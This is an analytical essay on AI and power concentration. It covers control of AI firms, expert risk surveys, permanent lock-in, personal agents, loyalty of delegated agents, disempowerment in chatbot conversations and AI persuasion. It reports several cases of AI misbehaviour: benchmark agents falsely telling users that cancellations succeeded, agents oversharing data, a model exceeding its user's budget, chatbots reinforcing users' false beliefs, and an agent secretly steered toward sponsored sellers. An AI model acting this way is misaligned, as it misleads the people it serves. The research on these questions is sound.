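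The voters in this story could still elect someone who would stand up to Apex. They don't, because almost everything they read and hear passes through systems that the two companies control. Events also outpace elections. If AI packed ten years of economic change into two, a four-year term would cover twenty years' worth. An invented story can't show how likely any of this is, but it gives a reason to check whether the companies that advise real governments also profit from the decisions.

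### Who controls an AI company?

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people worry a lot about whether humans will control AI but too little about "who controls those who control the AI". Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, points out that one AI system can do many kinds of work and that its maker can sell it anywhere in the world. The leading companies could therefore come to control much of the cognitive labour that other businesses and governments rely on. They could withdraw their services from a country, with the effect of a national strike, or harm a firm they disliked by refusing to serve it.

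Carvalho presents a few people or one company deciding for everyone as an extreme possibility, and it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. A company has little power to threaten customers who can switch to another supplier within a week. Market share doesn't measure how hard switching would be, so the dominance of three companies in the business market, which Chin and colleagues point to, isn't enough to establish that those companies have such power.

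Who can use a company's power depends on its internal rules. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owned about an eighth of the shares in 2025 but controlled a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a non-profit board had the final say when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff could override the board in practice because the company could not run without them. If AI had replaced most of the staff, a threat to leave would have had little effect. The same would be true if staff wanted to remove a chief executive.

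Governments also have leverage over AI companies, because they can regulate them, withhold contracts and, in an emergency, direct what they produce. During the Second World War, Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers. Carvalho expects AI companies to become partnerships between business and the state, because their products have obvious military uses. In such a partnership, officials could demand access to models that the public cannot use, and companies could win exemptions from ordinary rules by pointing to foreign competition. The partnership may be harder to restrain than a company or a ministry alone, since the regulator would depend on the business it is supposed to regulate.

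### How experts rate the danger

A Delphi study surveys experts several times, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons so that they can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant for example more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would take no further action against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, affordable steps. These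 were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no further action | Chance of catastrophe, practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

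The severity scores are so close that their order means little. Each expert also picked the three risks from the full list that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%.

"Loss of human agency and autonomy" ranked lower, outside both the five most severe risks and the five that experts chose most often. It covers people handing key decisions to AI, or losing some control over their own lives because AI makes those decisions. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% if governments and organisations took practical steps.

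This doesn't show that rule by a few people would be worse for autonomy than dependence on AI. The scale measures harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions, and people could lose much of their agency within five years without any of these changing much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find sudden harms easier to picture on this scale than gradual ones. One expert listed loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, which might be the only time to prevent the worst outcomes.

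The 18% figure covers more than dictatorship. The definition of power centralization also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in this risk. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The figures suggest that experts take power concentration about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, but they are less reliable as evidence of how likely it is.

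The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, most responsible for dealing with the risks. Forethought says the leaders of largely the same organisations are best placed to seize power.

### Could it become permanent?

Lock-in means that nobody can realistically change a distribution of power or a set of goals any longer. Hadshar describes how AI could remove three things that have ended regimes in the past. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting. AI could continue to pursue dictators' goals after they died. And if one power ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign rival to defeat it. Even the survival of several states might not prevent lock-in if AI enabled them to make promises they could never break. For instance, one state might use threats to make the others recognise its regime for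 ever.

A family that rules a country could order its AI systems to preserve the family's ownership of all land, and forbid anyone, including its own descendants, to change the order. Customs and laws usually drift because each generation understands them a little differently. The AI systems could prevent this drift by keeping exact copies of the order, checking one another against it, and enforcing it through police and courts that they run.

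This arrangement would have weak points. At some point the systems would have to decide whether "land" includes a floating city or a mine on the Moon. If they may interpret the order, their decisions could slowly move away from what the family wanted, but if they may not, they could meet a situation they have no response for, which is how control fails according to Ashby's law of requisite variety. The systems might also have had other goals all along. Forethought warns that coup leaders could unknowingly rely on AI that later takes power from them, which would end the family's rule without giving anyone else a say. Family members could also fall out before they agree on an order, or decide they want to be able to change their minds. Nobody has seen an institution of this kind, so there is little basis for estimating how long it would last.

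The family would also lose some control. Chin and colleagues count being able to drop a goal as part of being in control, and the family's descendants would be subject to an order they could not withdraw. The same problem applies to more admirable goals. Thoughtful Romans and Victorians believed their values were sound, and Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of either society had become permanent policy.

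### Rivals, open models and the trouble with remedies

Many people would resist a small group's attempt to take over, including most of those who are powerful now. Hadshar counts this as one of the best reasons for hope, since almost all of today's leaders would lose if one group won. But rivalry between companies, parties and courts within a country protects the people who live there better than rivalry between countries does. Competition between the United States and China does not stop either government from dominating its own citizens, and it can be used to justify merging a country's AI companies into a single project.

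Some people might welcome concentrated power because it could make the world safer. A single AI developer would have no competitors and could take more time over safety. A single world power would have no other great power to fight. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce these dangers without putting anyone in sole charge. The struggle to become the sole power could also make competitors more reckless.

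Another possible safeguard is open models, which anyone can download and run. If they stay close to the best private models, no company can keep powerful AI to itself. But the faster AI progresses, the more a given lag matters. If open models were six months behind and AI research sped up tenfold, that gap would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Even with equal models, people won't have equal power if one company can run a million copies and a citizens' group can afford only a hundred. For this reason, Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Some models may be too dangerous to release to everyone. Their developers could instead give access to several independent bodies, such as a legislature and outside auditors.

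Remedies can also concentrate power. If a government supervises AI companies more closely, an executive will find it harder to seize power, but a president may find it easier. Strict security has a similar drawback because it slows the spread of AI to everyone else. Hadshar still thinks strict security would reduce concentration overall, since insiders would find it harder to tamper with a system's loyalties. Even talking about the danger could increase it by giving ambitious people ideas or persuading rivals that they must act first.

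The more promising remedies divide power instead of moving it. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup, and that developers train AI to obey the law and have it tested for hidden loyalties. A strong leader might be able to abolish many of these rules, but some would be harder to remove because they depend on more than one party, such as limits that an AI company builds into the systems it sells to a government. Leaders have a selfish reason to accept such rules while they are unsure who will end up with the most power. A president who agrees to limits on military AI gives up some power but gains protection from the next president and from the head of an AI company.

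### Is rule by a few people worse than rule by AI?

Carvalho suggests that an AI oligarchy or tyranny may not be much better than a catastrophe in which AI itself turns on people. Hadshar is unsure whether concentrating power in humans or in AI would be worse, and expects many scenarios to involve both. By Pettit's standard, people would be unfree whether humans or AI held the power.

Everyday life could still be very different under human rulers than under an AI system. Human rulers often want something from the people they rule, such as obedience, admiration or revenge, and those who are willing to seize power may be crueller than most. An AI system that cared nothing about people might leave their marriages and beliefs alone, but it might also take the land and energy they need without meaning them any harm. Human rulers need air and food themselves. They may have friends and children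 who live among everyone else, and someone might persuade them to change course. Hadshar adds that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, and might let everyone live in great comfort, though nothing would oblige them to.

Whether it would be worse to be ruled by a few people or by an AI system depends largely on which people and which system. Most people would prefer a kind ruler to a cruel or indifferent one, whether that ruler was a human or a machine. The choice is harder if both would treat people equally well or badly. In Bales's terms, a dictator does not disenfranchise humanity, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. It is unclear whether that should matter to someone who has no say either way.

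## Would personal AI agents give individuals more control?

Personal AI agents act for one person, for instance by negotiating, buying things and dealing with officials. They could give people control over matters that they now leave to landlords, employers and online platforms because fighting back takes too much time or money. A small group could dominate everyone else if only its members had good AI advisers, and giving everyone good advisers would reduce that danger.

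*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that personal agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants, and so shift power away from platforms and firms. A landlord might add a $90 cleaning charge to the rent every spring, and the tenant might pay it because a lawyer would cost more. An agent could read the lease in seconds, find that the charge is unlawful, explain the rule to the tenant and prepare a small-claims case. It could then find the three hundred other tenants whom the landlord has overcharged and help them act together.

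In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 statement, Meta says it wants to give everyone their own superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Meta says others in the industry instead plan to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on a dole. The statement doesn't explain who could change a person's system or what would happen when two people's goals conflict.

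### Bargaining at scale

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes a way to settle such conflicts. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were free, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal that suited both. In practice, they face the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the agreement, so governments impose general rules that treat trivial and serious harms alike. Krier thinks AI agents could lower these costs enough that private agreements would replace many of the rules. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could ask the agents of diesel lorries for a fee to use the street, and each would either pay or send its lorry by another route.

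Suppose a music venue could earn an extra $3,000 a month by staying open until two in the morning. The noise would cost each of the forty households nearby $50 a month in lost sleep, or $2,000 in total. Staying open late is therefore worth $1,000 a month more to the venue than it costs the neighbours. If the households have a right to quiet, the venue could offer each of them $60 a month to give it up.

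| Who holds the right | Cost of bargaining, per household | Result | Households' gain or loss | Venue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Nothing | Venue pays $2,400 and opens late | +$400 | +$600 |
| Households | $40 | No deal, so no late opening | $0 | $0 |
| Households | 50 cents | Venue pays $2,400 and opens late | +$380 | +$600 |
| Venue | Any amount | Venue opens late and pays nothing | −$2,000 | +$3,000 |

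At $40 per household, bargaining would cost $1,600, which is more than the deal is worth. Agents that bargained for 50 cents would make the deal worthwhile again. But if the venue has the right to make noise, cheaper bargaining would not help the households. They would pay at most $2,000 for quiet, and the venue would want at least $3,000. The music would play just as it would if they had a right to quiet and bargaining cost nothing, but they would be $2,400 a month worse off.

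Krier accepts that starting entitlements decide who ends up richer, and would begin with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics. Wealth also affects the price people will accept. A household behind on its rent might accept $51 for noise that a rich household would not tolerate for $500, so noisy and dirty businesses could buy their way into poor areas cheaply. Krier responds that ten thousand residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and demand a much higher price. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, residents would have equal votes instead of bidding with money, though someone would still have to decide which matters are for sale.

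One household could also hold out for more. If thirty-nine accept $60 and the last demands $600, the venue might pay, because the total of $2,940 is still below $3,000. A demand for $700 would push the total above $3,000 and end the deal. Krier suggests that households join a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least it would accept and software offers the venue a single deal at the same price for every household. Krier says nobody would gain by exaggerating, but if all forty must agree, the household with the highest minimum sets the price. By claiming $74 instead of $50, that household could raise everyone's payment to $74. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related limit in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and may walk away, no unsubsidised procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. Agents can bargain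 faster, but they can't remove people's reasons to bluff. Krier would also make people regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim, which would discourage bluffing but burden those who really value quiet highly.

Krier would keep the state, because courts would have to enforce the agreements and nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen. Practical work is at an early stage. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme for the British research agency ARIA in which agents act as people's "faithful representatives". Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a community experiment in which agents introduce attendees to one another, propose dinners and negotiate shared decisions.

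### When one side has the better agent

The venue might be able to afford a better agent than its neighbours. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, including electronics, cars and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model. To compare strong and weak agents, they used deals with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, on both sides as the baseline. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they replaced it as the buyer and received 7% to 14% less when they replaced it as the seller. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, also exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases when it was the buyer.

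Those models are now old, and no real person stood to lose anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had agents trade their real belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, it randomly gave each person either its leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5.

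Sellers with an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers with a Haiku agent, and buyers with an Opus agent paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair, giving those by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The trial was small and the traders were colleagues, but it suggests that people may not notice when they have a worse agent.

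A more capable agent does not always get the larger share of the gains from a deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who privately knew the demand for a product agreed on a quantity and a payment with a seller. Stronger models created more total value. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. But the division of the gains depended more on which company made the model. When copies of one model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Against other companies' models, Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller.

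How patient each agent was instructed to be had an even stronger influence. This setting accounted for 90% of the differences in division that the experiment's design could explain. Anyone can change such a setting for free, but in bargaining theory the advantage comes from being more patient than the other side, so it shrinks if both sides make their agents more patient.

People may also differ in how well they instruct their agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents. Results varied between people at least as much as when they negotiated in person, partly because some were better at getting an agent to pursue their goals. Imas, Lee and Misra call this skill "machine fluency". In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Better models may need less skilful instructions,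 but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

### Does it help if everyone has one?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between access to agents, their quality, and the number a person can run. Someone running a thousand agents is more like the head of a large workforce than a person with a better tool.

Suppose each side's chance of winning the dispute over the cleaning charge equals its share of the total effort, and the landlord can put in five times as much effort as the tenant. The tenant's chance is then 17%. If AI multiplies both sides' effort by ten, the tenant's rises from 1 unit to 10 and the landlord's from 5 to 50, so the tenant's chance stays at 17%. If AI instead adds 10 units to each side, the totals become 11 and 15, and the tenant's chance rises to 42%. Agents would therefore make people more equal if they added roughly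 the same amount to everyone's abilities, but not if they multiplied everyone's abilities by the same factor.

There is some reason to expect the more equal result. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments could give people vouchers for agents, much as they provide public defenders. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents of the same kind brought sharply falling returns, so a landlord's thousandth agent might add little. But companies can charge more for agents that plan better and are more reliable, and larger firms can connect their agents to data that nobody else has.

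People could still gain even if their relative power stayed the same. A tenant who used to pay without complaint would have some chance of winning a dispute, and could learn about their rights without taking anything from anyone else. But contests can become wasteful. A reader commenting on Krier's essay observed that effort can be a useful signal, and that employers find it harder to match people to jobs now that AI lets applicants send out hundreds of tailored CVs. If every tenant and landlord could file unlimited claims, courts might face a similar problem.

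### Platforms and providers can steer an agent

An agent that shops or books travel usually works through someone else's website. Pattison and colleagues describe how platforms block agents, often secretly, using terms of service and laws written with simpler bots in mind. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary ruling suggested that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues propose instead that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would identify whom they act for, and platforms could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents in digital markets, also predicts that much will depend on whether agents work across platforms or only within one, since an agent confined to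 Amazon could not tell its user that another shop was cheaper.

A platform that allows AI agents can still manipulate them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models on simulated bookings. To succeed, an agent had to choose the right option, share only necessary data, ask permission where the user required it and report truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, while a simple program written for the task scored 100%. When a form included two unnecessary fields marked "recommended", the share of bookings in which agents overshared data rose from 2.4% to 58%. In a separate test, websites made it hard to cancel a subscription. In 184 of 440 failed attempts, the agent told its user that it had succeeded. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with more.

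The company that provides an agent has even more influence, because it can change the agent itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers. Its user gets a suitable product within budget and notices nothing, but misses a lower price. Meta earned almost all its revenue from advertising when it promised everyone a superintelligence that knows them deeply, so it would have an obvious reason to give such instructions. (If a few companies supplied most agents, they could steer whole populations in this way.)

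### When the chooser is not the one who benefits

Disloyal agents also undermine a central argument for markets. The first welfare theorem in economics states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible change could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

The proof starts from the assumption that some other arrangement would make at least one person better off than the market does and nobody worse off. Anyone who would be better off must have been unable to afford their share, or they would already have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they chose, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the difference on something better. The arrangement would therefore cost more, at market prices, than everything the economy can supply, which is impossible. This reasoning assumes that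 people choose what is best for them within their budgets. Perrier (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economies* that this assumption can fail when an AI agent chooses for them.

Perrier uses the delegation divergence, D(d) = U_d − W_π(d), to measure the problem. The delegate is d, and π(d) is its principal, the person it acts for. U_d is how highly the delegate's objective rates an option, and W_π(d) is how good that option really is for the principal, counting their rights and the institutions around them as well as the goods they get. U_d and W_π(d) must use the same scale.

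Suppose a traveller's AI assistant hires an AI travel agent, which hires an AI booking agent. Each rates a sponsored hotel somewhat more highly than whoever gave it the task does.

| | Quiet hotel | Sponsored hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to the traveller | 100 | 85 |
| Assistant's rating | 100 | 91 |
| Travel agent's rating | 100 | 96 |
| Booking agent's rating | 100 | 103 |

The three links add 6, 5 and 7 points to the sponsored hotel, so the booking agent's divergence is 18. No single link would have changed the choice, but together they lead the booking agent to pick the wrong hotel. Adding the three agents' divergences (6, 11 and 18) would count the earlier gaps again, because each divergence is already measured from the traveller's welfare. Increments can also cancel out, for instance if the last agent gave sponsored hotels lower scores.

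The traveller loses 15 points of welfare. Perrier proves that this loss cannot exceed the booking agent's divergence on the option it chose minus its divergence on the best option, which is 18 − 0 = 18. The harm comes from unequal errors, which can change the agent's ranking. If the agent had overrated both hotels by 18 points, it would still have chosen the quiet one.

Perrier's theorem states conditions under which the market is efficient again. Delegates must either share their principals' objectives or face costs that lead them to choose what their principals would have chosen. A penalty that took 4 points off the booking agent's rating of the sponsored hotel would be enough, because it would lower that rating to 99, below the alternative's 100. In practice, Perrier suggests liability, audits or disclosure of how developers trained the agent. Society must also settle in advance whose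 welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does. Every right that affects people's welfare must have a price, an owner or legal protection. Nobody may manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation, and buyers must be able to verify what they are getting and who is liable for it. The theorem also requires the usual market conditions that nobody is powerful enough to set prices and that some small change would always make each person better off.

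These demanding conditions guarantee efficiency, but a market that fails them may still be efficient. The theorem doesn't directly cover Krier's bargains, because a venue and a coalition of forty households negotiate a price instead of accepting one. But a disloyal agent would do similar damage there. A household whose agent undervalued sleep might sell its quiet for $40 and lose $10 a month.

Even perfectly loyal agents would not determine who holds power. The venue's late opening is efficient whether the households receive $2,400 or nothing. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can also be Pareto efficient, because any redistribution would make the owner worse off. Perrier's theorem compares outcomes under a fixed set of assigned and protected rights, so it cannot show that those rights are fair.

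### What would make an agent loyal?

Lawyers have fiduciary duties to put their clients' interests first and, normally, not to represent both sides of a dispute. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that these duties don't currently extend to conversational AI. One company could therefore supply agents to the venue and to all forty households, as Anthropic did for both sides in Project Deal.

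In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers should owe fiduciary duties to people who use an AI assistant over a long period, because developers control the assistant's behaviour and memory, users cannot check what developers do, and the assistant's design invites people to rely on it. Lange derives four duties. Loyalty forbids developers from putting their own interests before the user's. Care requires them to look for harms that users can't see themselves. Good faith limits the purposes for which they may change the assistant, and candour requires them to tell users about important changes in advance.

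A developer could violate the duty of loyalty without harming anyone, just as a trustee violates it by investing a client's money in the trustee's own business, even if the investment does well. In Lange's view, a company that trains its assistant to keep people engaged has such a conflict of interest. The company should remove the conflict or, if it can't, prevent it from affecting the assistant, for example by separating the engagement teams from those that design the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity.

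Lange cites critics of a similar proposal for online platforms who doubt that anyone could enforce such duties on a huge scale and worry that the fiduciary label would discourage stronger regulation. Another drawback is that, under the duty of care, a company looking for hidden harms has to watch its users more closely.

Krier relies more on competition to make agents serve their users. An agent must obey the law and its provider's terms, but within those limits it should serve its user. Krier expects people to leave providers whose agents don't. This requires people to notice bad service, which participants in Project Deal mostly did not. They must also be able to switch providers. After several years, an agent may know its user's health, finances and habits, and a replacement would know none of this. Lange therefore recommends that users be able to take their history with them where technically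 possible, and that developers give them time to adjust before a major change.

People could avoid depending on a provider by running an open model on their own computer. Nobody could then change it without their consent, but they would need suitable hardware and some technical skill. Owning the agent also doesn't guarantee good service, since the worst model in Liu's test had a success rate of only 2%. Lange's theory leaves open who, if anyone, would owe these users fiduciary duties.

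An agent could avoid many mistakes by asking its user before every step, but then the user would hardly have delegated anything. In Liu's test, however, the models that served users best also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The simulations of assistants and bystanders showed that a loyal agent can still harm third parties, so laws that protect other people would be needed even if agents were excellent.

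### Is it still self-direction?

Many people seem to want control as well as a good result. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help available in each game. An Advisor recommended moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plans, and a Delegate made moves that the player couldn't veto. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains. Groups without AI in an earlier study achieved 54%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Groups with the Advisor did no better than those without AI, yet 44% of the players said they would choose the Advisor next time, and only 19% the Delegate. Many cited control as a reason, but nobody had told them how good the AI was, so some may not have trusted it.

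In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he probably wouldn't have made the purchase himself. A better agent would have checked what he had at home. Even an agent that never made such mistakes would still be acting on a prediction of what its user wants, whereas a client normally tells a lawyer what to aim for and approves any settlement.

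People whose agents reliably achieve their goals are in control in Chin and colleagues' sense, provided they can still change those goals. It is less clear whether they are part authors of their lives, as Raz requires. A parent who negotiated with the venue's owner in person might learn that the business was failing and accept less money, or realise that the noise bothered them more than they had thought. A sufficiently good agent might predict these changes of mind and reach the same deal, and it is hard to say whether the parent would then have lost anything by not negotiating it themselves.

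## Are choices made with an AI's help still a person's own?

An assistant that carries out a person's wishes may also have helped form them. People ask chatbots whether a friend has treated them badly or which party has the better plan, and act on the answers. If those answers replace their own judgement, people could get everything they ask for without really directing their lives. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI replaces people's judgement and how easily it changes their minds.

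### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. For example, a chatbot disempowers a woman if it convinces her that her partner has stopped answering her messages because he is having an affair, when he is really working nights. It also disempowers her if she believes in forgiveness but adopts its verdict that forgiving him would be weak, or if she sends him a furious message that it wrote and that doesn't reflect her values. Because the definition concerns how well people see, judge and act within their circumstances, not how good those circumstances are, a prisoner can be less disempowered in this sense than a millionaire.

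Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for instance whether a user was handing moral judgements to the AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" counts as matching a "severe".

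Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might give someone a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of use.

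In most of these conversations, the AI gave verdicts that users had asked for, rather than forcing a view on them. Distorted beliefs usually grew when the AI agreed with the user. For example, the AI confirmed a user's suspicion that colleagues or the police were watching them, and the user came back with a larger conspiracy. When users asked about a partner, the AI told them firmly that the partner was "toxic" or that the user must leave. In some conversations, the AI supplied romantic messages fifty or a hundred times and advised the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

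Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or moved home because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message that the AI wrote and then regretting it. The summaries include phrases such as "It wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

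Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their values, but still more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because people don't know which of their beliefs are false.

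This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train assistants. The researchers tested a model of the kind used to score answers during training, using 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Such training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't reliably correct it.

Over the year, moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain this, because rates also rose within those subjects. The rise began soon after Anthropic released two new models, but it was spread over several months, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users would have had technical failures to complain about. The study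 therefore cannot establish what caused the increase.

The study also covers only one product, and two of its four authors, including Sharma, worked for Anthropic, which makes it. The findings are not favorable to the company, and the authors published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone from a first request for advice to a settled habit.

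### How easily can AI change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

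| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

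In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can get people to sign petitions, but that its effects on attitudes do not predict its effects on actions, so it was worth measuring behaviour as well as opinion.

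Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect of AI on a new donation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no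 question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

These results are compatible, because a chatbot can persuade people only about subjects they discuss with it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend 15 minutes on one proposal, whereas someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives a chatbot little chance to discuss economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Campaigns also have difficulty getting voters to talk to chatbots. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one American firm sent over 3 million text messages to voters and got about 35,000 conversations, a little over 1%. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is still no evidence that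 AI persuasion works outside studies.

Even so, a shift of one percentage point among ten million users would change 100,000 answers, and a company that already runs a popular chatbot could attempt it at little extra cost. Assistants may also influence people more on personal matters than on politics, though neither experiment tested this. People bring up their quarrels and illnesses unprompted, which gives an assistant many more chances to influence them than an economic policy does.

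The size of an effect is also a poor guide to whether it threatens autonomy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the open conversation may have respected people's autonomy more than the covert chatbot did, although it influenced them far more. But people need time and knowledge to inspect reasons, and they have little of either when they are given 37 claims in 15 minutes.

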